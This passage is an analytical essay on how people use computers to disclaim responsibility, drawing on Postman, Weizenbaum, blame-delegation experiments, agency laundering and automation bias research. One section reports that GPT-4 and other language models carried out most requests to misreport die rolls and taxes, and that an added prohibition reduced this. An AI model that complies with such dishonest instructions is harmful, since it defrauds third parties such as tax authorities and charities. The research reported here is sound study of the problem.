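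The phrase can also persuade the listener without persuading the speaker. If the official believes it, she feels less responsible, and if the claimant believes it, he blames her less. Postman's definition does not separate these effects, but his own conduct illustrates the difference. He called such explanations "humbug", yet admitted that he had occasionally used one under pressure and that nobody had ever replied "Garbage in, garbage out". His listeners may have handed responsibility to the computer, but he knew who had decided and was using the computer to deflect blame.

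### Why bureaucracies gain most

Postman regarded bureaucracy as a set of techniques for reducing the information an organisation must handle, such as the standard form that turns a person's circumstances into ticked boxes. Its only built-in aim is efficiency. He described the typical bureaucrat as someone who judges a decision by how it affects the running of the office and takes no responsibility for what it does to people. He took as the model of such a bureaucrat Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps and claimed at his trial that he had dealt only with the technical problems of moving them.

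Officials could disclaim their decisions long before they had computers, but according to Postman, the computer gives them something that appears to have made the decision. Unlike most machines, which do work, computers direct it, so they are especially useful to organisations that exist to direct other people's work. They also seem intelligent and impartial, which draws attention away from the people in charge. This benefits the institution, because people complain less about a decision when they believe a computer made it. Postman cited the Pentagon and the American tax authority as institutions that justify decisions this way. He thought automation made such institutions more imposing without correcting the defects in their assumptions.

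Postman went too far when he suggested that Eichmann might never have had to answer for his actions if he could have said that computers directed the Jews to the crematoria. Eichmann claimed that he had only followed orders, and an Israeli court convicted him anyway. Judges who reject that defence have little reason to accept it when the defendant blames a computer instead of a superior. Blaming a computer can work at a service counter, where nobody has time to argue, but it may fail in a court that has months to examine the excuse.

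### Weizenbaum and the program nobody understands

Postman drew on the work of Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Some users refused to believe they were talking to a machine. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people also disclaim decisions because programs had become so complex that nobody understood the basis for their output. As a result, managers, physicians and other decision-makers did not feel responsible for the consequences.

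Weizenbaum had already made the central distinction in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), an article in the journal *Science*. It described two programs, Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for mathematics, that rested on explicit theories. Someone who thought Mathlab had given a wrong answer had either found a programming error or disagreed with a particular piece of mathematics, and could argue about it with a mathematician. But governments and armies, he wrote, also relied on huge patchworks of programming techniques with no theory behind them, including the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. In a passage that appears in *The Limits of Computation*, a study of his ideas, he warned that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output. He thought that without a theory to agree or disagree with, questions of right, wrong and justice could not arise.

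Knowing how a program works in general does not solve this problem. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture on Weizenbaum's argument, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A person may understand how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move.

Weizenbaum and Postman would judge the benefits officer differently. If her fraud score is a sum of points from a one-page table, Weizenbaum's argument does not apply, because she could add up the points herself and object to any of them. Postman's argument still applies, because "the computer has determined" sounds just as final when the calculation is simple. If nobody, including the vendor, can explain why a claim scored 87, her disclaimer is partly true on Weizenbaum's argument, since she lacks knowledge that she would need to defend the decision.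 On Postman's argument, the disclaimer is the same illusion in both cases.

The two complaints would also need different remedies. A program that gives its reasons would address much of Weizenbaum's complaint, although he thought that computers should not handle some matters at all, including law cases and psychotherapy. It would not address Postman's if officials kept talking as though the program made the decision.

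Weizenbaum held people responsible even when their programs were hard to understand. He complained that they had given up the duty to ask their own questions, and so asked how to make a large data bank safe but never whether they needed one. Someone in a department can still explain why it bought scoring software, even if nobody can explain a particular score.

### A score gives no orders

Milgram would have had trouble recognising a computer as an authority. His definition of the agentic state, which Watters quotes, describes someone open to "regulation by a person of higher status". The experimenter in his laboratory gave orders, watched whether the participant followed them, and could be disappointed. A fraud score does none of these things. Far fewer participants obeyed when the experimenter was absent, and a fraud score is even less of a presence than he was.

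Postman could not appeal to Milgram's results, because in a later chapter of *Technopoly* he wrote that the obedience study "is not science", although he found it fascinating and terrifying. He argued that its conclusions applied only to people in laboratories under the conditions Milgram had arranged, and that Milgram had no idea why 35 percent of his participants refused. Postman borrowed the term "agentic shift" from Milgram but did not rely on his findings. His argument therefore gets little support from the shock experiments and is not much weakened by doubts about Milgram's theory.

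A defender of Postman can answer that the real authority is the institution that installed the system. The welfare department bought the software, chose the threshold and told its officers to work through the flags. When the officer stops a flagged payment, she is carrying out the department's wishes, which she learns from the flag. The department has everything the score lacked: it outranks her, it can check which flags she ignored, and it has managers who can be disappointed in her. This answer also fits the success of the prod that mentioned only "the experiment".

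This is a good reply, but it makes the computer less important than Postman thought. If the department is the authority, a memo or a printed rule should relieve the officer of responsibility as well as a computer does. The reply also doesn't cover someone who consults a program at home, where no employer has told him to follow it. Researchers could test the reply by giving three groups the same recommendation on behalf of the same institution, one through a manager, one through a rule book and one through a program. The groups should feel equally responsible if only the institution matters, but the program group should feel least responsible if Postman was right about computers in particular.

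The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on Eichmann's trial, objected to describing people's actions as obedience. As Watters recounts, she argued that people who appear to obey in political and moral matters are giving their support, even when they are small cogs in a strict hierarchy. By this reasoning, the officer who acts on the department's flags is supporting the department, however much she feels like its instrument. Arendt's argument concerns whether the officer is responsible, not whether she feels responsible, so Postman's account could be right about her feelings even if Arendt was right about her responsibility.

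### An early interview study

Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, investigated whether people who blame a computer really mean it. They interviewed 29 computing students at a leading research university in California for an hour and a half each. All were men, because the researchers could not find enough women on the course. The students considered two hypothetical cases. In one, a medical system gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, an employment system rejected a qualified worker. Each case had three versions, one with no human involvement, one with a low-ranking operator, such as a hospital orderly, and one with a qualified person in charge, such as the attending physician.

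Of the students, 79 percent said that computers could make decisions and 45 percent said that computers could have intentions, but only about 21 percent consistently blamed the computer for the errors. More than half of the students must therefore have thought that computers could make decisions but not consistently blamed the computer. This is direct evidence against the idea that people who think a computer makes decisions will readily hold it responsible. Every student who said that computers could make decisions also said that these decisions differed from human ones.

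The students' reasons for blaming computers were also unlike their reasons for blaming people. The percentages here are shares of the reasons they gave, averaged over the stories, and not shares of the students:

| | Reasons for blame | Reasons against blame |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | It took part in the events that led to the harm (96 percent) | It lacks the kind of agency that blame requires (97 percent) |
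| People | They fell short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence (80 percent) | They met a reasonable standard (55 percent) or deferred to an authority (41 percent) |

Those who blamed the computer were therefore mostly treating it as a cause, which is a much weaker charge than negligence. The students were more willing to excuse a person for deferring to an authority. Friedman and Millett do not say that this authority was the computer, and it could as easily be a doctor or an employer. This part of the evidence supports Milgram, or the reply that the institution is the authority, better than it supports Postman's claim about machines.

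A more basic limit of the study as a test of Postman is that the students judged other people's errors, so their answers show whom they held responsible, not what an operator feels. Friedman and Millett also do not report whether the students who blamed the computer blamed people less. A student could blame both, and responsibility has been transferred only if people receive less blame. At most six students blamed the computer in any version, so the sample was also too small to show reliably whether a human's involvement made a difference.

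A fifth is still a notable share among students who knew how software works. Friedman and Millett concluded that designers should make clear which human is responsible for the consequences of using a system. Rudakova (2024), in *Recognizing the Agentic Shift*, applies Postman's idea to present-day AI and proposes that the systems themselves should alert users who are about to hand over their judgment. She does not test the proposal, and it has an obvious difficulty, since a user who stops deferring on the AI's instruction is still following the AI.

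### What the account predicts

Postman doubted that research on human behaviour could refute a theory, but experiments can test some of his claims. The most direct is that people feel less responsible when they act on a system's output. If so, an officer who wrongly stops a payment after a system flags it should feel less responsible than one who makes the same mistake on her own, even if both had the same information and were equally free to let the payment through.

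If Postman is right, people will also defer more to a system that looks authoritative, whether or not it is accurate. He described HAGOTH, a $1,500 machine that connected to a telephone and was meant to detect whether a caller was lying. It measured stress in the caller's voice and showed the result with eight green and eight red lights. An advertisement said that green meant no stress and therefore truthfulness, so a calm liar would pass while a nervous honest person would fail. If people follow such a machine only because they overestimate its accuracy, they should stop once they are clearly informed of its errors, but if its air of authority matters in itself, they should still defer to it somewhat.

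Finally, if the agentic shift extends to computers, most people who say "the system decided" should believe it. They should say it in anonymous interviews, where the excuse gains them nothing, as well as to angry claimants, and they should also say it about decisions that turned out well. An officer who sincerely felt like the system's instrument would take little credit for catching a real fraud, whereas one who was using the system as an excuse would take the credit and mention the software only when something went wrong.

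## The view that the machine serves as cover

Postman told people what "the computer has determined" even though he knew that a person had decided. On the view that the machine serves as cover, most people who blame a system are doing the same. They know that they or their organisation made the decision, and they point to the system to lessen the consequences, which might be a penalty, an argument with a claimant or a bad conscience.

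### Why it can pay to follow a score

The view does not require any special state of mind. Suppose the benefits officer suspects that a flagged claim is honest. If she stops the payment and the claimant was entitled to it, she can say she followed the department's system. If she approves it and the claim is fraudulent, she has to explain why she ignored a warning.

Suppose, for illustration, that the second mistake would bring her four times as much blame as the first. If she cares only about blame, she will stop the payment unless she is more than 80 percent sure that the claim is honest. At exactly 80 percent, her expected blame is the same either way, because a four-in-five chance of the smaller blame equals a one-in-five chance of blame four times as large. She can therefore follow the software even if she thinks it is poor, and a judge deciding whether to release a defendant with a high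 risk score could do the same.

Organisations can gain in a similar way. A manager who wants to cut spending can lower the threshold for a red flag from 80 to 70, and the extra stopped payments will look like the software's findings. Businesses already sell this kind of cover, with a person in place of the software. The McShane Group, which supplies temporary executives to companies in trouble, advertised that an interim executive could make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings" (quoted in Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012, *Shifting the Blame*).

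These incentives make the view plausible but do not prove it, because an officer who sincerely trusted the score would stop the same payments. Better evidence comes from experiments that vary how much a person gains from cover and test whether she relies on it more when the gain is larger. These experiments examine how people use cover to ease their own conscience and to avoid blame from others.

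### Cover from one's own conscience

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid reproaching themselves. In his theory, people behave well partly because they expect to think badly of themselves if they don't. They can avoid this self-reproach while keeping their moral standards if they see their actions in a way that makes the standards seem not to apply. The methods he listed include displacing responsibility onto an authority, diffusing it among a group, giving a harmful act a mild name, playing down the harm and blaming the victim. An officer who says she "actioned a flag" when she cut off a man's income is using a mild name, and she can also displace responsibility onto the score.

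Milgram thought the situation could put a person into a state he was not free to leave. In Bandura's theory, people disengage their moral standards selectively, when they want to do something those standards forbid. If Bandura is right, the officer should rely on the score more when she has something to gain from doing so.

Someone who deceives herself seems not to know what she is doing, whereas the cover view says that people do know. Experiments on "moral wiggle room" suggest how both can be true. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang used the term in a 2007 paper. Participants in their experiment chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, they could see that a stranger would get $1 if they took the $6 and $5 if they took the $5. About three-quarters took the $5. Another version hid the stranger's payoffs, which might or might not conflict with the participant's own. Participants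 could reveal them for free by clicking a button, but many did not. When the payoffs did conflict, fewer than half of participants chose the equal split.

The participants who did not click knew they might be hurting someone and chose not to find out. An officer who could open the wage records but prefers not to is in a similar position, so her ignorance is a weak excuse.

Delegation can have a similar effect. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), who found that participants divided money less fairly when they could have someone else do it. Hamman and colleagues' explanation was that the person who delegates feels less responsible, and the person who acts feels that he is only carrying out orders.

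### Cover from other people

Bartling and Fischbacher, two economists, measured how much blame a person avoids by delegating. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a player A, a player B and two receivers. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 for each receiver. Player A could also hand the decision to B, who then chose between the same two options. Afterwards, one receiver could give up a point to take away up to seven from the other players. Each point was worth about $2.40, and the receivers said in advance how they would respond to every outcome.

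The researchers treated the points that receivers took away as a measure of attributed responsibility. In a later version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40 percent chance of choosing the unfair split.

| What led to the unfair split | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it, and could have delegated to B | 4.27 | 0.75 |
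| A delegated, and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it, and could have delegated to the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A delegated, and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B spared player A about 69 percent of the punishment he would have received for choosing the unfair split himself. To test whether people delegated for this reason, the researchers ran another version in which the receivers could not punish anyone. Only 17 percent of the A players delegated, compared with 56 percent when the receivers could punish. Most of the others took the larger share for themselves. This is the clearest evidence for the cover view because the two versions differed only in the threat of punishment.

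Delegation was a gamble, because B chose the fair split more often than not. It was still the most profitable option when punishment was possible, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. Players seemed to learn this. In a version with ten rounds and changing groups, the share who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five, and receivers did not start punishing delegators more.

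The receivers may have had a good reason to spare A. Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure that makes each player responsible in proportion to how much his move raised the probability of the unfair split. Based on how participants behaved, that probability was about 39 percent before anyone moved. A's delegation raised it to 40 percent, the share of B players who chose the unfair split, and B's choice of that split raised it to 100 percent. A therefore accounts for about 1 of the 61 percentage points, or roughly 2 percent of the responsibility. This measure predicted punishment better than models in which receivers care only about unequal payoffs or bad intentions.

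By the same measure, the department would have very little cover in the benefits office case. Player A gave the choice to someone who could still choose fairly, whereas a manager who sets the software to stop every payment with a score above 80 has already largely decided what will happen to those claimants.

But people do not follow this reasoning consistently. The measure assigns no responsibility to chance, yet A avoided about 36 percent of the punishment by delegating to a die. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which one player could take all of a go-between's $10, leaving the go-between nothing to share with a recipient. An observer punished this player less than one who kept the $10 instead of sharing it, although the go-between had no choice.

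Cover also works better when nobody can tell who decided. In an experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), chance sometimes imposed a bad division of money on a recipient, who could not tell whether it came from chance or from the other player. Players tended to take advantage of this by choosing the bad division themselves. Similarly, a claimant who hears that the algorithm flagged his claim usually can't tell whether the officer had already made up her mind.

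The die is the closest of these devices to an automated system, but a fraud score might provide better or worse cover. It might provide better cover because, unlike a die, it appears to have reasons behind it. It might provide worse cover because the department chose the threshold, whereas player A could not change the die's odds. Bartling and Fischbacher also did not measure how responsible the A players felt. Their results show that people expect to avoid blame by delegating and usually do, but these people may still have a clear sense that they caused the outcome.

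### How organisations end up with nobody to answer

In her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained how an organisation can have cover that none of its staff set out to create. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she was concerned with answerability, which is broader than the legal question of who must pay.

She identified four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a later paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, explain them using a definition of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, under which a person is to blame for a harm if he caused it through a faulty action. The barriers make it harder to establish this, or to make anyone answer for it:

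- With many hands, it is hard to tell who caused the harm. In the benefits office, engineers wrote the software, a manager set the threshold and the officer clicked.
- If people accept bugs as unavoidable, nobody seems to be at fault for them. The vendor could describe the double-counted wages as the sort of error all software has.
- When people make the computer a scapegoat, they treat it as the culprit and stop looking for a person.
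- Ownership without liability means that a company can profit from software while its terms of service disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

Nissenbaum feared that nobody would step forward after a harm, either because people were puzzled about who was to blame or because they were avoiding blame. Only avoidance fits the cover view. Her four barriers to accountability show that people can avoid blame without lying, but not how common avoidance is.

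Cooper and colleagues add a condition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defined accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain himself to a "forum", such as a court, an oversight committee or a journalist. The forum can question him and judge his answers, and he may face sanctions. Telling a claimant which program produced his score does not give him a forum if nobody has to answer his questions about it.

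Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), describe agency laundering, which is often more deliberate. A money launderer mixes illegal cash with legitimate income so that all of it looks legitimate. In agency laundering, a person mixes her own decision with some other process so that the process seems to have made it. Their example is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she gives the decision to a committee of people she knows oppose the subject, and when its supporters complain, she says that the committee decided.

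Rubel and colleagues define agency laundering by five conditions:

1. A person is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. She ensures that something else, such as a committee or a program, plays a causal part in them.
3. She states or implies that it has qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far she herself caused the outcome.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for events for which she is responsible.

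The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had set up a committee because she believed in democratic decisions, she might have expected the same result, but she would have had to explain only her decision to set it up.

Uber's app reminded drivers when they were close to an earnings goal, to keep them on the road. Rubel and colleagues do not count this as laundering, because Uber's role was plain and a spokesperson openly explained the practice. The app also predicted periods of "surge pricing", when fares would rise, and the company's co-founder Travis Kalanick said that "the market is setting the price". Rubel and colleagues consider this laundering because Uber had designed the pricing and used the predictions to get drivers to work.

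The definition also explains why using a system as cover is wrong even when the decision was a good one, because people with a legitimate interest in a decision are entitled to the reasons for it, and the launderer prevents them from asking. But none of the five conditions requires the launderer to know that she is doing this. Rubel and colleagues apply the concept to Facebook, whose advertising software had offered advertisers anti-Semitic categories of users, and say it applies even if the company was merely negligent. A manager who sincerely believed in his fraud software could therefore launder his agency, so a case of laundering does not prove that anyone knowingly used the machine as cover.

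The writer Dan Davies places even less weight on motives. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands a decision to a rule or procedure, so that the people affected cannot reach anyone able to change it. For instance, when an airline turns a passenger away, the gate agent cannot change the policy, and the managers who wrote it never meet the passenger.

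Davies adds that complaints disappear into the sink, so the organisation does not learn that its rule is harming people. A 2023 post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association) notes that a program can only take in the kinds of data it is equipped to receive, so an applicant cannot tell it about an unusual circumstance. This could make the problem worse. If the benefits software has no field for "my employer reported my wages twice", the claimant has to find a person, and under this arrangement that person can only read him the score.

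An accountability sink protects staff as well as managers, since an employee who cannot change a decision cannot fairly be blamed for it. But an organisation might adopt one because it is cheap or because it treats everyone alike, so its existence is weak evidence that anyone wanted to avoid blame.

### The die-roll experiments

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about machines as cover. It used a standard test of honesty in which participants see die rolls and report the numbers for money, in this case one cent per point. Every participant saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

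In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 people in the United States to one of four conditions. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the rest had a simple program do it and differed in how they instructed it:

- Those who wrote rules specified which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- Those who chose training data picked one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
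- Those who set a goal turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study had 801 participants and differed from the first mainly in that people could report for themselves instead of using the program, which about half did. The second study's figures for the three delegation conditions cover only the participants who chose to delegate, and they closely matched those from the first study.

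| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest in both studies |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95 percent |
| They wrote explicit rules for the program | About 75 percent |
| They chose its training data | About 50 percent |
| They set its goal | About 15 percent |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable it is to cheat. A person who writes a rule to report a six whenever the die shows a one has to spell out the lie, while a person who turns a dial towards profit can tell himself or others that he never asked the program to lie. They had predicted more cheating with the training data and the dial, but had not expected honesty to fall as far as it did among people who wrote explicit rules.

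The 15 percent figure is close to the 14 percent that random settings would produce, since only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But random settings do not explain how far people cheated. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent. Random settings would produce about one in six. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

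It is less certain that participants wanted deniability. A dial marked "maximize profit" might suggest that the researchers consider profit an acceptable goal, so people who turned it up may not have thought they were cheating. Changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" made little difference, but the dial still presented profit as a legitimate choice. The researchers also asked participants about feelings such as guilt and responsibility, but found no clear pattern. The results show that people cheated more with the vaguer controls, but not that they felt less responsible for it.

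### Vagueness matters more than the machine

If a machine provided special cover, people should ask it to cheat more readily than a person. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words for both a human and a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate among people who had written explicit rules. They did not ask the machine for significantly more cheating than the human (p = 0.12). Outside raters who read the instructions saw no difference between the two.

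A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that a 35 percent tax would go to the Red Cross. This time they intended the machine to declare slightly less than the human, an average of 82.9 percent of their income compared with 85.0 percent (p = 0.001). Köbis and colleagues point out that even this small gap could add up to a lot of money across a whole tax system.

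These comparisons suggest that the vagueness of the instruction matters much more than whether a machine receives it. When a program did all the reporting, honesty ranged from about 75 to 15 percent depending on how people instructed it. When the form of instruction stayed the same, honesty was nearly the same whether people instructed a human or a machine. A manager who tells his deputy to "get the numbers up" might have much the same cover as one who sets a goal for a program.

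Participants who wrote their own instructions could be vague, but they cheated less than those who used the dial. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Another instruction, quoted in the press release, read "please cheat for the maximum". But most of those who wrote instructions asked for honest reports. People may find it easier to cheat by choosing an option that someone else has prepared than by writing even a hint themselves.

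The evidence does not rule out a special role for machines. Each participant in the third study wrote to both the human and the machine, and may have wanted to be consistent. In another study, participants chose an agent based on its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents of either kind, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. No one compared people who set a dial for a machine with people who set the same dial for a human, which would be the most direct test.

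Other research also suggests that delegating to a machine does not generally make people selfish. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied a game in which players contribute to a common fund and all risk losing money if it falls short. Players cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents. People who set a rule in advance can use it to commit themselves to being generous, not only to hide selfishness.

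### When the subordinate refuses

Human subordinates are less useful as cover because they may refuse dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited other people to carry out the written instructions and paid them for complying. According to the press release, they still complied with only 42 percent of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task and 26 percent in the tax task, while GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, complied with 93 and 61 percent.

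The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which usually complied just as readily. The most effective remedy was to explicitly forbid misreporting in a sentence added to the user's instruction. Companies have since replaced all four models, so these rates do not show how current systems would respond. The difference between a subordinate who may refuse and a tool that carries out its settings is more lasting, because the dial in the first two studies controlled a simple program that could not refuse.

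Machines also make it easier to give dishonest instructions often. A manager who wants to underpay a thousand people might need many clerks to go along with it, but he only has to change one setting in a program. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence. If the department's software records who lowered the threshold and when, the manager may have less cover than if he had spoken to his staff in a corridor.

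### What the view predicts

If people use machines as cover, they will defer to machines more when blame is likely. An officer would follow more flags after a newspaper reported on fraud that her office missed, even if the software were no more accurate. She would also follow more if her manager reviewed only the flags she ignored. Bartling and Fischbacher found support for this prediction when the delegate was another person: 17 percent of participants delegated without the threat of punishment, and 56 percent did with it. The researchers ran the die version only with punishment, so they could not test whether fear of blame also makes people delegate to a device.

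A second prediction is that people will choose vague instructions when they stand to gain from a dishonest result. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated more with a vague control, but the participants were given that control and did not choose it. They had also expected more people to delegate when the control was vague, but about half did so with either control. This counts against the idea that people seek deniability, although they could gain at most 25 cents from cheating and may not have thought it worth the effort. A better test would let people choose between writing rules and setting a dial, and vary how much they could earn by cheating. More people should choose the dial, the vaguer option, as the reward rises.

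If this view is right, people should also defer less when the machine no longer protects them from blame. If the department told its officers that they would take the same blame for a wrongly stopped payment whether or not the software had flagged it, an officer who wanted only cover would start to rely on her own judgment, while one who believed the score was right would still follow it.

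## The view that people misplace trust and attention

On the third account, most people who defer to a machine are making an ordinary mistake of trust or attention, and conscience plays little part. An officer who keeps following the score after it has stopped protecting her may trust it too much or be too busy to look at anything else, like a driver who follows the satnav down a closed road.

Researchers call this pattern automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice even though she could have seen that it was wrong. The benefits officer made an error of commission if her screen showed the same wages twice and she stopped the payment anyway. She would make an error of omission if she approved a claim with a forged payslip because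 its score was only 12.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx describe a 1992 simulator experiment in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters did so, although other instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

### Why conscience may have little to do with it

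Neither of the first two accounts easily explains errors of omission. Milgram's participants knew they were pressing a switch, and the players who delegated an unfair split knew they had a choice to make. But an officer who never opens an unflagged claim doesn't know there is a decision to make, so she cannot feel that it belongs to someone else or plan to blame the software for it.

People also make errors of commission when they have no need for an excuse. In laboratory experiments, they follow wrong advice about the position of a needle on a gauge, where a mistake harms nobody. They make more errors when checking takes more effort, as one would expect if the cause were attention. This suggests that people would often defer to machines even if guilt and blame didn't matter at work, though it doesn't prove that guilt and blame never matter there.

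### An experiment with gauges

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known laboratory test in 1999. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes how eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

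Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the map and gauges were always accurate. A student who doubted the aid only had to look at another part of the screen to check it. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

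| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

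On average, the students thought that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. They stopped watching the gauges even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain this. Their beliefs made some difference, though, because the more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made.

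The result for wrong instructions is harder to interpret than the one for missed events because it has no comparison group. Students without an aid had no instructions to follow. As Skitka points out, the aid always recommended doing something, while the gauges often indicated that no action was needed, so some students may have followed the aid because they preferred acting to waiting.

Skitka then tried several remedies in an experiment with 144 students. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction made a difference. Students told in training that they must check each instruction still followed about as many wrong ones as the rest. Only students who learned about the two kinds of error did better, following on average 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The students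 had little reason to seek protection from blame, and ignoring an explicit rule to check instructions would not have protected them.

### Where the attention goes

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and tried to explain them. They connected automation bias with complacency, in which an operator monitors a machine less closely than she should because it usually works. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The students' manual task was the moving target, which needed their hands and eyes throughout, while the gauges needed them only occasionally.

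Past reliability strengthens the effect. Every time an operator checks a system and finds nothing wrong, she has a little more reason to skip the next check. A failure might make her more careful, but a reliable system rarely fails, and she may not notice when it does because she has stopped checking.

Suppose the benefits officer handles forty claims a day, the system gets 5 percent of them wrong, and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking every claim would take 400 minutes and uncover two errors at most. If the error rate fell to 1 percent, she would need about 1,000 minutes of checking to find each error. She would have less reason to check as the system improved, even if she cared about claimants as much as ever.

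According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey also found that the bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. It is also stronger when the system does not indicate how confident it is in each case. A screen that reads "stop payment" should therefore lead to more errors than one that lists the two wage entries and leaves the officer to draw her own conclusion.

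People can misplace trust and attention even without competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased errors of omission by 33.3 percent and errors of commission by 65.8 percent compared with no advice. The researchers attributed this partly to students looking at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

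A larger experiment suggests that both effort and trust affect whether people correct an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors.

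### Failing to look and failing to believe

An officer who follows a wrong score may never have opened the wage record, or she may have read it and trusted the score more. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. In between, a person may look at the contrary information but not take it in.

Skitka tried to find out which explanation was right by showing people both sources of information. Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. They made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Overall they had no preference for the computer, and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar study with 69 students and an imaginary car also found no overall preference. Skitka concluded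 that the students in the flight experiments had failed to check the gauges, rather than checked them and discounted what they saw.

In real work, however, people are rarely given exact reliability figures, and other researchers have found that people sometimes drop their own judgment in favour of a system's. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, both alone and with AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they gave up their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Time pressure did not make the experts adopt wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

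Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 bad changes, about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, as automation bias. But the pathologists did the same thing in the 29 good changes, and they could not know beforehand how any change would turn out. A person who is unsure of her own estimate may reasonably defer to a tool that has been right before. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however confident the user is. This standard is sensible for judging a habit of deferring, but poor for judging a single decision. By that standard, the pathologists' habit was slightly harmful at worst, because chance could easily produce a difference of 38 to 29.

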